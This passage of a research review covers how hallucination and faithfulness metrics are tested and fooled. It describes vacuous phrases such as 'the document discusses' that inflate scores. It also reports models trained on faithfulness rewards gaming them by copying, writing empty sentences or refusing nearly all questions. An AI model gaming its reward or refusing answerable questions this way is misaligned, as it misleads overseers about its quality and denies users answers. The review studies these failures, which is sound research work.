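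A final report also doesn't show where an error began. One component of a research agent may summarize a page badly, and another may then cite that summary accurately. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* therefore checks the work of each component in three open research systems, sampling about 200 sentences per component across 20 tasks. If the component that writes the report repeats an unsupported claim introduced by an earlier component, training only that component to follow its input more closely won't remove the claim.

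## How well the metrics detect additions, and how they can be fooled

Researchers test a metric either by comparing its scores with human labels on real outputs or by inserting known errors into a text and checking whether the score falls. Both tests can make a metric look better at detecting unsupported additions than it is.

### Comparing scores with human labels

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three annotators label every sentence of 2,250 machine-written news summaries. The annotators found at least one error in 92% of the BBC summaries and 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail ones. A metric that gives BBC-style summaries lower scores will therefore agree fairly well with the annotators across the whole collection, even if it can't tell a faithful BBC summary from an unfaithful one.

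To avoid this problem, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of differences between datasets and between summarization models:

| Metric | Method | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Entailment | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | Entailment, one grammatical link at a time | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| QAGS | Question answering | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | Question answering | −0.01 | 0.02 |
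| BERTScore (precision) | Similarity between words | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The entailment-based metrics did better than the question-answering ones, but none of the four worked well on BBC summaries, where statements from outside the article were especially common. BERTScore did best there, although it wasn't designed to check facts. Its correlation with annotators' judgments came mainly from detecting statements they couldn't verify in the article, probably because added facts tend to introduce words unlike those in the source.

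This comparison did not include attribution metrics. They usually rely on an entailment model or a prompted language model to check each claim, so they miss the same errors as that model and are also affected by any mistakes in splitting the text or matching citations.

### Inserting known errors

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set out five conditions that a metric should meet:

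1. **Boundedness.** Scores lie between that of an unrelated summary and that of a human reference summary.
2. **Sensitivity.** The score falls as the number of errors rises.
3. **Robustness.** This holds for different types of error.
4. **Generality.** It also holds in different domains.
5. **Human correlation.** Scores agree with human judgments of real outputs.

To test the second condition, they inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries and correlated the number of errors with the average score. On BBC summaries, FEQA gave these averages:

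| Inserted errors | Wrong names and other entities | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| One | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| Two | 20.1 | 26.6 |
| Three | 15.8 | 26.1 |

The correlation is close to −1 in both columns because the scores in both fall steadily. But three wrong entities lower a summary's score by 12 points, while three other errors lower it by less than 2, on a scale where an unrelated summary gets 1.2. A near-perfect correlation is therefore weak evidence that a metric would detect an error in practice.

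FEQA's success with inserted errors also didn't carry over to real ones. On 250 BBC summaries and 250 dialogue summaries written by a model, its correlations with the level of error were 0.04 and −0.03. A good metric would have a strongly negative correlation, but the best result among the ten metrics was −0.17.

The framework is also poorly suited to testing whether metrics detect additions. It treats the reference summary as the upper bound, although the journalists' BBC summaries often contained facts missing from the article. Gabriel and colleagues also expect an empty summary to score close to 0, which makes sense for a measure of quality but not for a measure of additions, because an empty summary contains none. A better test would take summaries that people had checked against their sources and add one plausible unsupported sentence to each.

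### Sensitivity to additions

*Sensitivity to additions* is the share of real additions that a metric flags, and it can be low even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose a test set has 100 faithful outputs, 80 with contradictions and 20 with additions. A checker that accepts 90 of the faithful outputs and catches 76 of the contradictions but only 4 of the additions has a balanced accuracy of 85% and a sensitivity to additions of 20%. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on hallucination detection, notes that if benchmark labels record only whether an output is hallucinated, they can't show whether a detector misses contradictions, additions or invalid inferences.

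RAGTruth, a collection of language model outputs, does separate additions ("baseless" information) from contradictions ("conflict"). Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, used it to test a detector that hides each word of an output and tries to recover it from the source. A word that the detector can't recover with confidence counts as hallucinated. The table gives the share of hallucinated characters that it found:

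| | Answers to questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious additions | 87.6% | 50.1% |
| Subtle additions | 91.2% | 37.7% |
| Obvious contradictions | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| Subtle contradictions | None in the data | 18.3% |

This detector is far better at finding additions than contradictions. A contradiction usually has a close counterpart in the source ("twelve beds" for "two beds"), which makes it look supported, while an addition often has none. But the detector's sensitivity to subtle additions falls from 91% to 38% between tasks, so a single figure for additions would mislead anyone using it on summaries. It also raises many false alarms, since less than half of the text it flagged was hallucinated.

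Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, compared several families of metric on news summaries that each contained only one type of error. These are the shares of summaries with additions that the metrics rejected:

| Metric | Added names and noun phrases: CNN and Daily Mail | Same, BBC | Added actions and events: CNN and Daily Mail | Same, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
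| QuestEval | 72.3% | 40.6% | 68.2% | 50.3% |
| QAFactEval | 79.1% | 55.1% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| *SummaC*, trained version | 76.4% | 64.5% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 63.2% | 74.2% | 52.7% | 83.4% |

No family of metrics scores best in every column. ChatGPT looks strongest on BBC summaries, but its balanced accuracy there was only 60% to 69%, depending on which generation of summarizer had written them. Since its sensitivity was around 80%, it probably also rejected about half of the faithful summaries. Most of the summaries came from summarizers that were already dated in 2022. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the metrics' balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower on summaries from the newest summarizers than on those from the oldest, whose mistakes were more obvious.

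### Causes, numbers, evaluations and background knowledge

There is little evidence on more specific kinds of addition. An invented cause, as in "Two nurses work at night because the clinic has twelve beds", belongs to FRANK's category of discourse errors. Both question-answering metrics correlated negatively with these errors and FactCC had almost no correlation, while DAE did best. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) tested three further models on FRANK and found that they generally did worst on this category too. The category also covers unclear pronouns and events in the wrong order, so there is no detection rate for invented causes alone.

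Huang and Lane give some idea of what a more recent detector misses. They prompted GPT-5-mini to mark hallucinated passages in the outputs collected in SHAM-Bench. Its marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that annotators had marked, or 74.9%. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 missed passages by cause:

| Reason for the miss | Share of missed passages |
|---|---|
| The human label was wrong | 64% |
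| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If GPT-5.4 was right about the labels, the detector found about 89% of the real errors. But no expert checked GPT-5.4's decisions, and it may miss the same errors as the detector because both come from the same developer. An error also counted as found if the passage the detector marked overlapped the annotator's at all, even if the detector's was much longer.

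"Subjective language" is the closest category to an added evaluation, such as "the clinic opened successfully". The study doesn't report how many evaluations there were to find, so the category's 3% share doesn't show that the detector is good at catching them. None of these datasets gives a separate detection rate for added numbers either.

Language model judges are at particular risk of missing additions from background knowledge. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, gave GPT models sources that contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models often judged consistency by their own knowledge instead of the source. A judge that does this would probably accept an unsupported addition if it were true.

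The rate of additions that a trained detector reports may also partly reflect its training data. Huang and Lane found that a detector trained on RAGTruth had an F1 score of 0.835 for marking the right words in RAGTruth's own summaries, but 0.323 on FaithBench, a collection of summaries by ten language models. Its training summaries contained few hallucinations, and it reported low rates on other datasets too, even where the true rates were much higher. Another detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, reported too many.

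### Scores that follow copying and length

A summary made of long quotations has little room for additions, so a metric can agree fairly well with human judgments just by rewarding copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested for this using *density*, the average length of the stretches a summary copies from its article. Density doesn't depend on whether the remaining words are accurate.

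On 16 systems' summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, FactCC scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings of faithfulness and 0.59 with density. For DAE, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone correlated with the human ratings about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC did.

This doesn't prove that the metrics measure copying. Human ratings are noisy, which lowers every metric's correlation with them, and a good metric should have some correlation with density because copied text usually is faithful. The stronger evidence comes from asking which of two systems is more faithful:

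| Measure | Right answers, all pairs of systems | Right answers, faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among faithful systems that mostly used their own words, the two learned metrics did worse than chance. The new metric, which was penalized in training for any internal information that could predict density, did better in both columns, so a metric doesn't need to rely on copying to get good overall results. Still, its 59% on these systems is not far above chance, and they are the ones that most resemble current models.

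Durmus and colleagues found similar shortcuts in metrics for dialogue. They calculated each reply's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, without giving the model the conversation. On one of three datasets, a simple combination of perplexity and length agreed with human ratings of reply quality better than any learned metric they tested. The learned metrics mostly correlated more strongly with one of these features than with the ratings.

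### Corrections, harmless edits and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace asked how much of a faithfulness score comes from such surface features. They trained a small neural network on six of them: shared word pairs, shared names, similarity of meaning between sentences, the share of new words, the share of new sentences, and how much the summary shortens the source. The network never compared individual claims with the source. On document summaries, it predicted human labels about as well as QuestEval, *SummaC* and UniEval (a language model trained to score several aspects of quality), and on dialogue summaries it did better than all three. It did worse than AlignScore, *MiniCheck* and GPT-4.

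A second network used the same features to predict the metrics' scores instead of the human labels. Its predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the real scores, and most weakly for UniEval and GPT-4. This is consistent with the metrics relying on surface features, but a metric that checked every claim properly could also produce predictable scores if faithful summaries tend to share those features.

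The researchers therefore changed the summaries directly. They took unfaithful summaries that people had already corrected with as few edits as possible, and compared the effect of these corrections with that of harmless rewrites by a GPT-4 model:

- **Corrections** raised the scores of AlignScore, *MiniCheck* and GPT-4 the most. *SummaC* and UniEval changed little, and QuestEval didn't change on average.
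- **Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source** left the original error in place but raised most scores. For QuestEval and *SummaC*, it helped more than correcting the error did. For AlignScore and UniEval, it helped about as much. *MiniCheck* and GPT-4 rewarded it less than a correction.
- **Rewording with a negation** while keeping the meaning lowered scores, especially for *MiniCheck*, UniEval and GPT-4.

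The researchers only spot-checked the rewrites, so a few may have introduced real errors. That can't explain why irrelevant source sentences raised scores.

Next, they looked for phrases that could inflate a score without any factual content. For each metric, they searched the top-scoring 20% of summaries for unusually common word pairs, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence endorsing the summary itself, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." This is a *vacuous sentence*, one that counts as supported but gives the reader no information.

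On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. For most of the trained metrics, this was more than the gain from replacing a small summarization model with a much larger one, though GPT-4 was harder to fool.

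The paper's examples, which the researchers picked for their effect, suggest how the metrics can be fooled. The last column below, added here, is the average of the first two scores.

| Metric | Unfaithful claim alone | Empty phrase alone | Both together | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck* | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
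| *SummaC* | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score equals the average of the two sentence scores, so reporting the lowest sentence score instead should defeat this version of the trick. For AlignScore and SummaC, the combined score is well above the average, so the phrase also raises the score in some other way.

Developers offer these metrics for use on arbitrary outputs, so failures on strange input matter, even though any metric may have them and no ordinary summary ends with "the document discusses". The phrases also came from the metrics' own top-scoring summaries, and irrelevant source sentences are not strange input. However, people chose the additions in these tests, and a generator in training would have to discover them.

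### Benchmarks and leaderboards in 2026

The two main public leaderboards for faithfulness to a source are LLM-AggreFact, which tests checkers by comparing their verdicts with human labels, and FACTS Grounding, which tests generators by having several language models judge the generators' answers.

On LLM-AggreFact, the leaders are still nearly tied at about 79.5%. The benchmark's creators also developed *MiniCheck*, and LLM-AggreFact's launch page listed Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the new leader and included a demo of it. Bespoke Labs, which makes that checker, advertises first place at 77.4%, but newer systems have since passed that score, including another commercial product, GauntletScore. Vendors can't change the human labels, but they can tune their systems to a public test set and advertise whichever result suits them. The headline figure also combines additions with contradictions, so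 it can't show which checker detects additions best.

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 860 public examples and 859 private ones, which it withholds to discourage developers from training on the test. Each example has a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document, so unsupported additions should count against a model even if they are true. But the language models that judge the answers may miss some of the same additions that other checkers miss.

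In December 2025, Google made this test part of a broader suite, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which also covers images, web search and questions that a model must answer from memory. The overall score is the wrong measure of unsupported additions, because a model can raise it by remembering more facts without becoming more faithful to documents. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the first overall ranking with 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Newer models have since replaced all three. Google runs the test and makes the top two models in that ranking, though the private examples and published confidence intervals give outsiders some protection.

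SHAM-Bench, from October 2026, tests whether detectors can mark the exact words that are wrong. No method did well across all its tasks. The detector trained on RAGTruth had the highest average F1 score, 0.518, but it had an advantage because about 41% of the benchmark's examples come from RAGTruth. GPT-5-mini came second and was the most consistent. Letting it reason before answering raised its score from 0.425 to 0.498.

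### When people disagree

A checker can't agree with human annotators more consistently than they agree with each other. In FRANK, annotators' agreement on whether a sentence was faithful had a kappa of 0.58. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority, but this slightly overstates agreement because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. When all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39, so detection rates by error type are also less certain.

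Separate research teams disagree too. Tang and colleagues combined nine datasets, found 100 summaries that one team had labelled faithful and another unfaithful, and settled these cases by hand.

Annotators can disagree about a sentence like "The clinic is staffed around the clock" without misreading anything, because a lenient annotator can accept the inference about daytime staff and a strict one can reject it.

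Suppose a test set has 80 clearly supported sentences, 10 clear additions and 10 borderline sentences like this one. Two checkers get every clear case right, but the lenient one accepts all the borderline sentences and the strict one rejects them all. Their balanced accuracy depends on how the annotators labelled those ten:

| Labels for the borderline sentences | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
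|---|---|---|
| All supported | 100% | 94% |
| Half and half | 83% | 97% |
| All unsupported | 75% | 100% |

The two checkers are equally good at reading, yet they can differ by 25 points, as in the table's last row, or by 6 points in the other direction, as in its first. By comparison, the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact are less than a tenth of a point apart.

More detailed labels would help. FaithBench's annotators could mark a passage as "questionable" or "benign" as well as "unwanted", although Huang and Lane had to reduce these labels to two for SHAM-Bench. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) goes further and proposes distinguishing several kinds of support. With such labels, a hospital and a newspaper could each decide whether to count sentences like "staffed around the clock" as additions.

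## What happens when a faithfulness metric becomes the reward

If graders encourage unsupported additions, an obvious remedy is to use a faithfulness metric as the reward. This usually reduces the additions, but a generator can also raise its score by copying the source, saying less, or making statements too empty for any checker to reject.

In an early test, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Paul Roit and colleagues rewarded a summarizer when an NLI model classified its summary as entailed by the article. In both automatic and human evaluations, the resulting summaries were more faithful, more concise and better focused on what mattered. But an entailment reward doesn't penalize omissions, so pushing harder for consistency can make summaries less informative or closer to extracts. A summarizer that wrote only "The clinic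 opened in May" would get a perfect score, because the clinic text fully entails that sentence.

### Why the reward favours copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, examined this problem in models that answer questions from retrieved passages. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, judged the passages to support:

R = supported sentences / all sentences.

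A sentence counted as *copied* if at least half its words were in runs of five or more words that appeared verbatim in the passages, and as *authored* otherwise. "The clinic opened in May and has twelve beds" is copied because the first five of its nine words match the source. "The twelve-bed clinic opened in May" is authored because its longest match, "clinic opened in May", is only four words.

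Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker supports, and let ρ = n_c/n be the share of sentences that are copied. Then

R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a) / n = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

If copied sentences pass the checker more often than those the model writes itself, R rises with ρ even though the model's own sentences have not become more reliable.

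Pham and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. The checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences and 4.2% of the copied ones, so the acceptance rates were s_a = 0.847 and s_c = 0.958. The expected reward for a ten-sentence answer is 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.87 if two sentences are copied and 0.94 if eight are. The gap between the two rates was 11 points on ASQA and 21 points on ELI5, where people ask for explanations and the retrieved passages often contain only part of the answer. Copying therefore earned a larger bonus on ELI5, where answers in the model's own words were needed more.

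Like the checker, the human annotators who labelled errors in 131,087 sentences of RAGTruth found far more in authored sentences (12.2%) than in copied ones (1.9%). Copied sentences really are more faithful, so a more accurate checker would not remove the incentive to copy.

### What the generators learned

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. They prompted all versions to answer in their own words. In the table, "exact match" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response, and a refusal is a response in which every sentence declines to answer.

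| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

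Plain GRPO nearly eliminated unsupported sentences, but it also shortened answers to about 14 words. By the end of training, 81% of responses contained no sentences the model had written itself. Copying alone cannot explain the reward of 98.9, because an answer made entirely of copied sentences would average only 95.8 at the original support rates. The model must also have become more selective about what it copied or wrote, which is easier in such a short answer.

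Llama-3.1-8B reached the same result in a different way. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8, with an exact match of 0.5%. Earlier tests had shown that people could inflate faithfulness scores by adding content-free phrases, and this model learned to produce such phrases during training.

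DPO shifted the model in the same direction as GRPO, but less. The researchers also tried DPO on pairs of answers that copied almost equally, where one answer was preferred only because more of its sentences had support. Copy share still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. Authored sentences pass the checker more often when they stay close to a passage's wording, which may be why training on a preference for supported answers led the model to copy more from the passages.

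GRPO makes the problem worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, along with 75.5% of the authored ones that were supported and informative, 58.8% of the vacuous ones, and only 20.7% of the authored ones without support. The training signal therefore discourages unsupported additions but hardly distinguishes supported, informative sentences from copied ones.

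### Why closing one shortcut opens another

The KL and copy penalties each limited copying, and refusals rose in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern *reward bias substitution*, in which a penalty on one unwanted feature shifts the optimization toward others that also raise the score. The same effect appeared in their length-penalty experiment, where shorter answers came with overconfidence.

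A small calculation shows how it works. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal end point of training gives each output a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β).

Suppose a model can respond to a question in three ways, with the illustrative rewards below, and β is 0.04, the value Pham and colleagues used.

| | Own words | Copied | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
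| Reward | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Share before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share after training | 11% | 83% | 6% |
| Share after training if a penalty cuts the reward for copying to 0.85 | 48% | 24% | 28% |

The penalty reduces copying below its starting level, as intended. But refusals now have the highest reward, and their share rises to nearly three times what it was before training. Raising β to 0.4 in the version without a copy penalty would hold the shares at 54%, 36% and 10%. These are close to the starting shares, so the model would have gained little from training.

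In the actual experiment, the copy penalty was just large enough to cancel the average advantage of a copied sentence. The checker evidently accepted most refusals as supported, because the average reward stayed at 92.0 even though nearly two thirds of the responses were refusals. Pham and colleagues tried only one strength for each penalty. The formula supports their argument that a stronger KL penalty would still favour every shortcut, but a different setting might have kept the shortcuts small enough to tolerate.

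Developers can easily miss a substitution if they test a corrected reward on a fixed set of outputs. Suppose they collect answers from the untrained model and confirm that the new reward no longer favours the copied ones. Only about 6% of those answers are refusals, so the test is weak evidence about a model that refuses most questions. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every output is known. To tell them apart, developers have to optimize against the corrected reward and examine the resulting outputs.

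The researchers also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported the evidence needed to rule out substitution. They recommend optimizing from at least two starting models, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For a faithfulness reward, reports should also include changes in the share of text copied from the source, vacuous sentences and refusals.

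### Crediting only what the model writes

Pham and colleagues propose a reward that blocks several shortcuts at once, called *Authored-Sentence Credit*. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. **It is authored.** Less than half of it is copied from the passages.
2. **It is not vacuous.** The checker does not accept it when given only the question in place of the passages.
3. **It is supported.** The checker accepts it when given the passages.

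The amount of credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence:

credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5).

This is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1, so a sentence that barely passes the checker gets a much lower reward than one with p near 1.

The second change is to GRPO's comparison. Instead of comparing whole answers, the method standardizes credit over all sentences from the eight answers to a question, so each sentence gets its own advantage. Suppose someone asks when the clinic opened and how large it is, and the pool contains only these four sentences:

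| Sentence | Result | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve-bed clinic opened in May. | Passes, with p = 0.9 | 0.85 | +1.73 |
| The clinic opened in May and has twelve beds. | Copied | 0 | −0.58 |
| The clinic has opened. | Vacuous | 0 | −0.58 |
| It has shortened waiting times in the district. | Unsupported | 0 | −0.58 |

Dropping the weak sentences from an answer doesn't raise the advantage of those that remain, although it would if the reward were an average over the answer. The table also shows a drawback, which is that training discourages the second sentence, a good answer, exactly as much as the invented claim about waiting times.

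The researchers trained four models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. The main measure was the share of authored sentences that another model, Gemma-4-31B, classified as unsupported. The new method lowered this share in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, copy share fell to 28.6%, answers grew to 81 words and exact match stayed at 44.9%.

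Other rewards also lowered the error rate, by medians of 31% to 36%, but the models usually copied more, gave shorter or emptier answers, or refused more often. On Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with a KL penalty led to a lower average error rate than the new method (3.1% against 5.4%), but the model refused to answer 44% of the questions.

The new method's advantage over the closest alternative is smaller than it first appears. The alternative also scores each sentence separately but gives full credit for any supported sentence, copied or not. Two model judges preferred the new method's answers to the alternative's only 51.5% and 51.1% of the time. The alternative counts as taking a shortcut mostly because it copied a median of 3.8 points more than the untrained model, above the researchers' limit of 3 points. At that limit, the new method has the lowest error rate among policies without a shortcut in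 18 of the 20 combinations, but this falls to 15 with a 5-point limit and 8 with a 10-point limit. The new method does write clearly more supported sentences of its own than the alternative, including about 40% more on Qwen3.5-9B.

Error rates under the Gemma judge are also low because only sentences it rejects outright count as errors. On ASQA, it found errors in 5.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences before training, while a held-out *MiniCheck* model found no support for 17.7% of them. Both rates fell after training, but neither is a dependable estimate of how often the model makes things up.

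Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement than the Gemma judge had reported. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they read one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the trained version, without knowing which model had written which. They judged 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences and 24.8% of the trained model's to be unsupported, a reduction of a quarter. The Gemma judge had reported a 38% reduction for the same model and dataset. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs of whole answers, the annotators preferred the trained model 22 times and the untrained one 12 times, and the rest were ties. The difference in preferences could be due to chance.

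The authored error rate leaves out additions attached to copied text. "The clinic opened in May, ahead of schedule" counts as copied, so the added "ahead of schedule" would not affect the rate. But when the researchers checked copied sentences too, the unsupported share still fell in 18 of the 20 combinations.

The clearest drawback is that the trained models rarely decline to answer. Refusals by Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA fell from 6.1% to 0.2%, although some questions had no answer in the passages. Across the models, a judge compared responses in 181 cases where the untrained model had rightly refused and the trained one had answered anyway. The trained model's answer won only 32% of these comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The three tests blocked the shortcuts the researchers had thought of, but training still reduced justified refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a reward for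 such refusals. They also note that ordinary faithfulness rewards already work well for applications that require verbatim quotation.

### True claims that do not answer the question

Rewards for factuality have similar problems, although they check claims against the web or the model's presumed knowledge instead of a given source. Xilun Chen and colleagues, who proposed one such reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), found that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers. Their reward therefore combines precision, detail and relevance. With S supported claims out of T, it is

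S / (1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂ × (relevance judgment).

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others, including *FLAME*. They rebuilt each one as its paper described, then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same tests. No method reproduced in full, and none clearly beat the unmodified model on the shared tests. Only two gains were significant. One came from a method whose answers had shrunk to a single word. The other, a small gain for Chen's method, disappeared under a slightly different scoring setting.

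The relevance term in Chen's reward can be too small to offset the gain from adding irrelevant facts. The released code sets λ₁ to zero and λ₂ to 0.1, so relevance can add at most 0.1. Suppose a biography makes ten claims and five are supported. The first term is 5/11, or 0.45. If the model adds ten well-known facts about something else, the term rises to 15/21, or 0.71. This gain of 0.26 is far larger than the relevance bonus.

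Some answers fit this pattern. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. These examples come from a run without the relevance term, but the model behaved in much the same way in a second run that included it.

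In the second run, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. This figure can't be attributed to training, because the rate was between 36% and 46% for every method that wrote long answers, with Chen's at the bottom of the range. The reproduction also ran for only 400 of about 3,700 training steps and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. The experiment shows that the reward allows padding, but not that the generator learned to pad.

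The failed reproduction is also limited evidence about the method because its training run was short. Chen and colleagues reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, while in the reproduction it rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. A full-length run might have come closer to the published gain, produced more padding, or both.

Amatya and colleagues also rescored all the long answers after removing irrelevant claims. Precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of fact-seeking instructions. These figures are upper limits, because two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

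Another of the five methods, *KnowRL*, shows how rewards can encourage refusal. It gives +2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which beats declining only when p is above two thirds. In four of the five runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the questions. It did not do so in the fifth, which combined the paper's own settings with its preliminary supervised training.

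On 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, the published *KnowRL* model went from 9 correct answers to 2 in the reproduction, while its refusals rose from 10% to 93%. Its score still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, as its paper had reported, because the score is the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

In summaries or answers based on documents, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source is like adding an irrelevant true claim. Such sentences raised most metrics' scores in the tests described earlier. A generator rewarded for the share of supported claims could add them to offset an invented claim about waiting times.

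### Where training on faithfulness has worked

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results so far. The researchers trained small models to turn hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. A detector marked possible errors in a model's draft, and the model revised the draft, sometimes several times. The researchers used the revision as the preferred output in DPO and the original draft as the rejected one.

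Clinicians who did not know which system had written each text found 29 errors in Llama-3.1-8B's instructions before training and 15 afterwards. The whole improvement came from unsupported additions, which fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. The clinicians' rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5 and fluency was unchanged at 4.05, which suggests that the model had not just learned to say less.

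The revision step may explain why. The model was instructed to remove unsupported content and to add important facts from the notes that the draft had missed, so the preferred texts were often more complete as well as more faithful. DPO also trained on a fixed set of pairs, which gave the model less opportunity to find weaknesses in the detector than repeated sampling against a score would have.

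In the same experiment, training the model to imitate instructions written by clinicians raised errors from 29 to 57, and 50 of the 57 were unsupported items. Clinicians usually draw on more than this one section of the notes, so these reference instructions contained outside facts, and the model learned to include details it could not have known.

The counts are small, and the figure of 15 comes from the better of the detector variants. In two other models, each checked by a single clinician, errors fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B.

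Another approach is to reward faithfulness in each step of a model's reasoning. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions from a given passage. When they rewarded only correct answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became more faithful to the passage but its reasoning became less faithful, much as the medical agent's evidence summaries had deteriorated.

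Their reward gives every reasoning step −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each step gets +1 or −1 depending on whether a checker finds support for it in the passage. The model soon exploited this by writing steps that were correct but added no information. The researchers responded by adding a growing penalty for sentences that closely resembled an earlier one, and another for repeated phrases.

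They also changed how the model generated its training examples. When the checker found an unsupported step, the model tried again from just before that step, which produced two attempts that were identical up to that point. With all the changes combined, the average share of faithful answers on five datasets rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, and accuracy rose from 44.9% to 62.3%. Ordinary GRPO reached 77.3% on faithfulness but lowered accuracy to 38.7%.

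Most of the gain in faithfulness depended on the second attempts. Without them, the step rewards and penalties together raised faithfulness only to 67.2%. Removing the penalty for uninformative steps had a much smaller effect, lowering faithfulness to 77.9%. On one of the datasets, the share of unsupported reasoning steps behind correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, as measured with a different model from the training checker.

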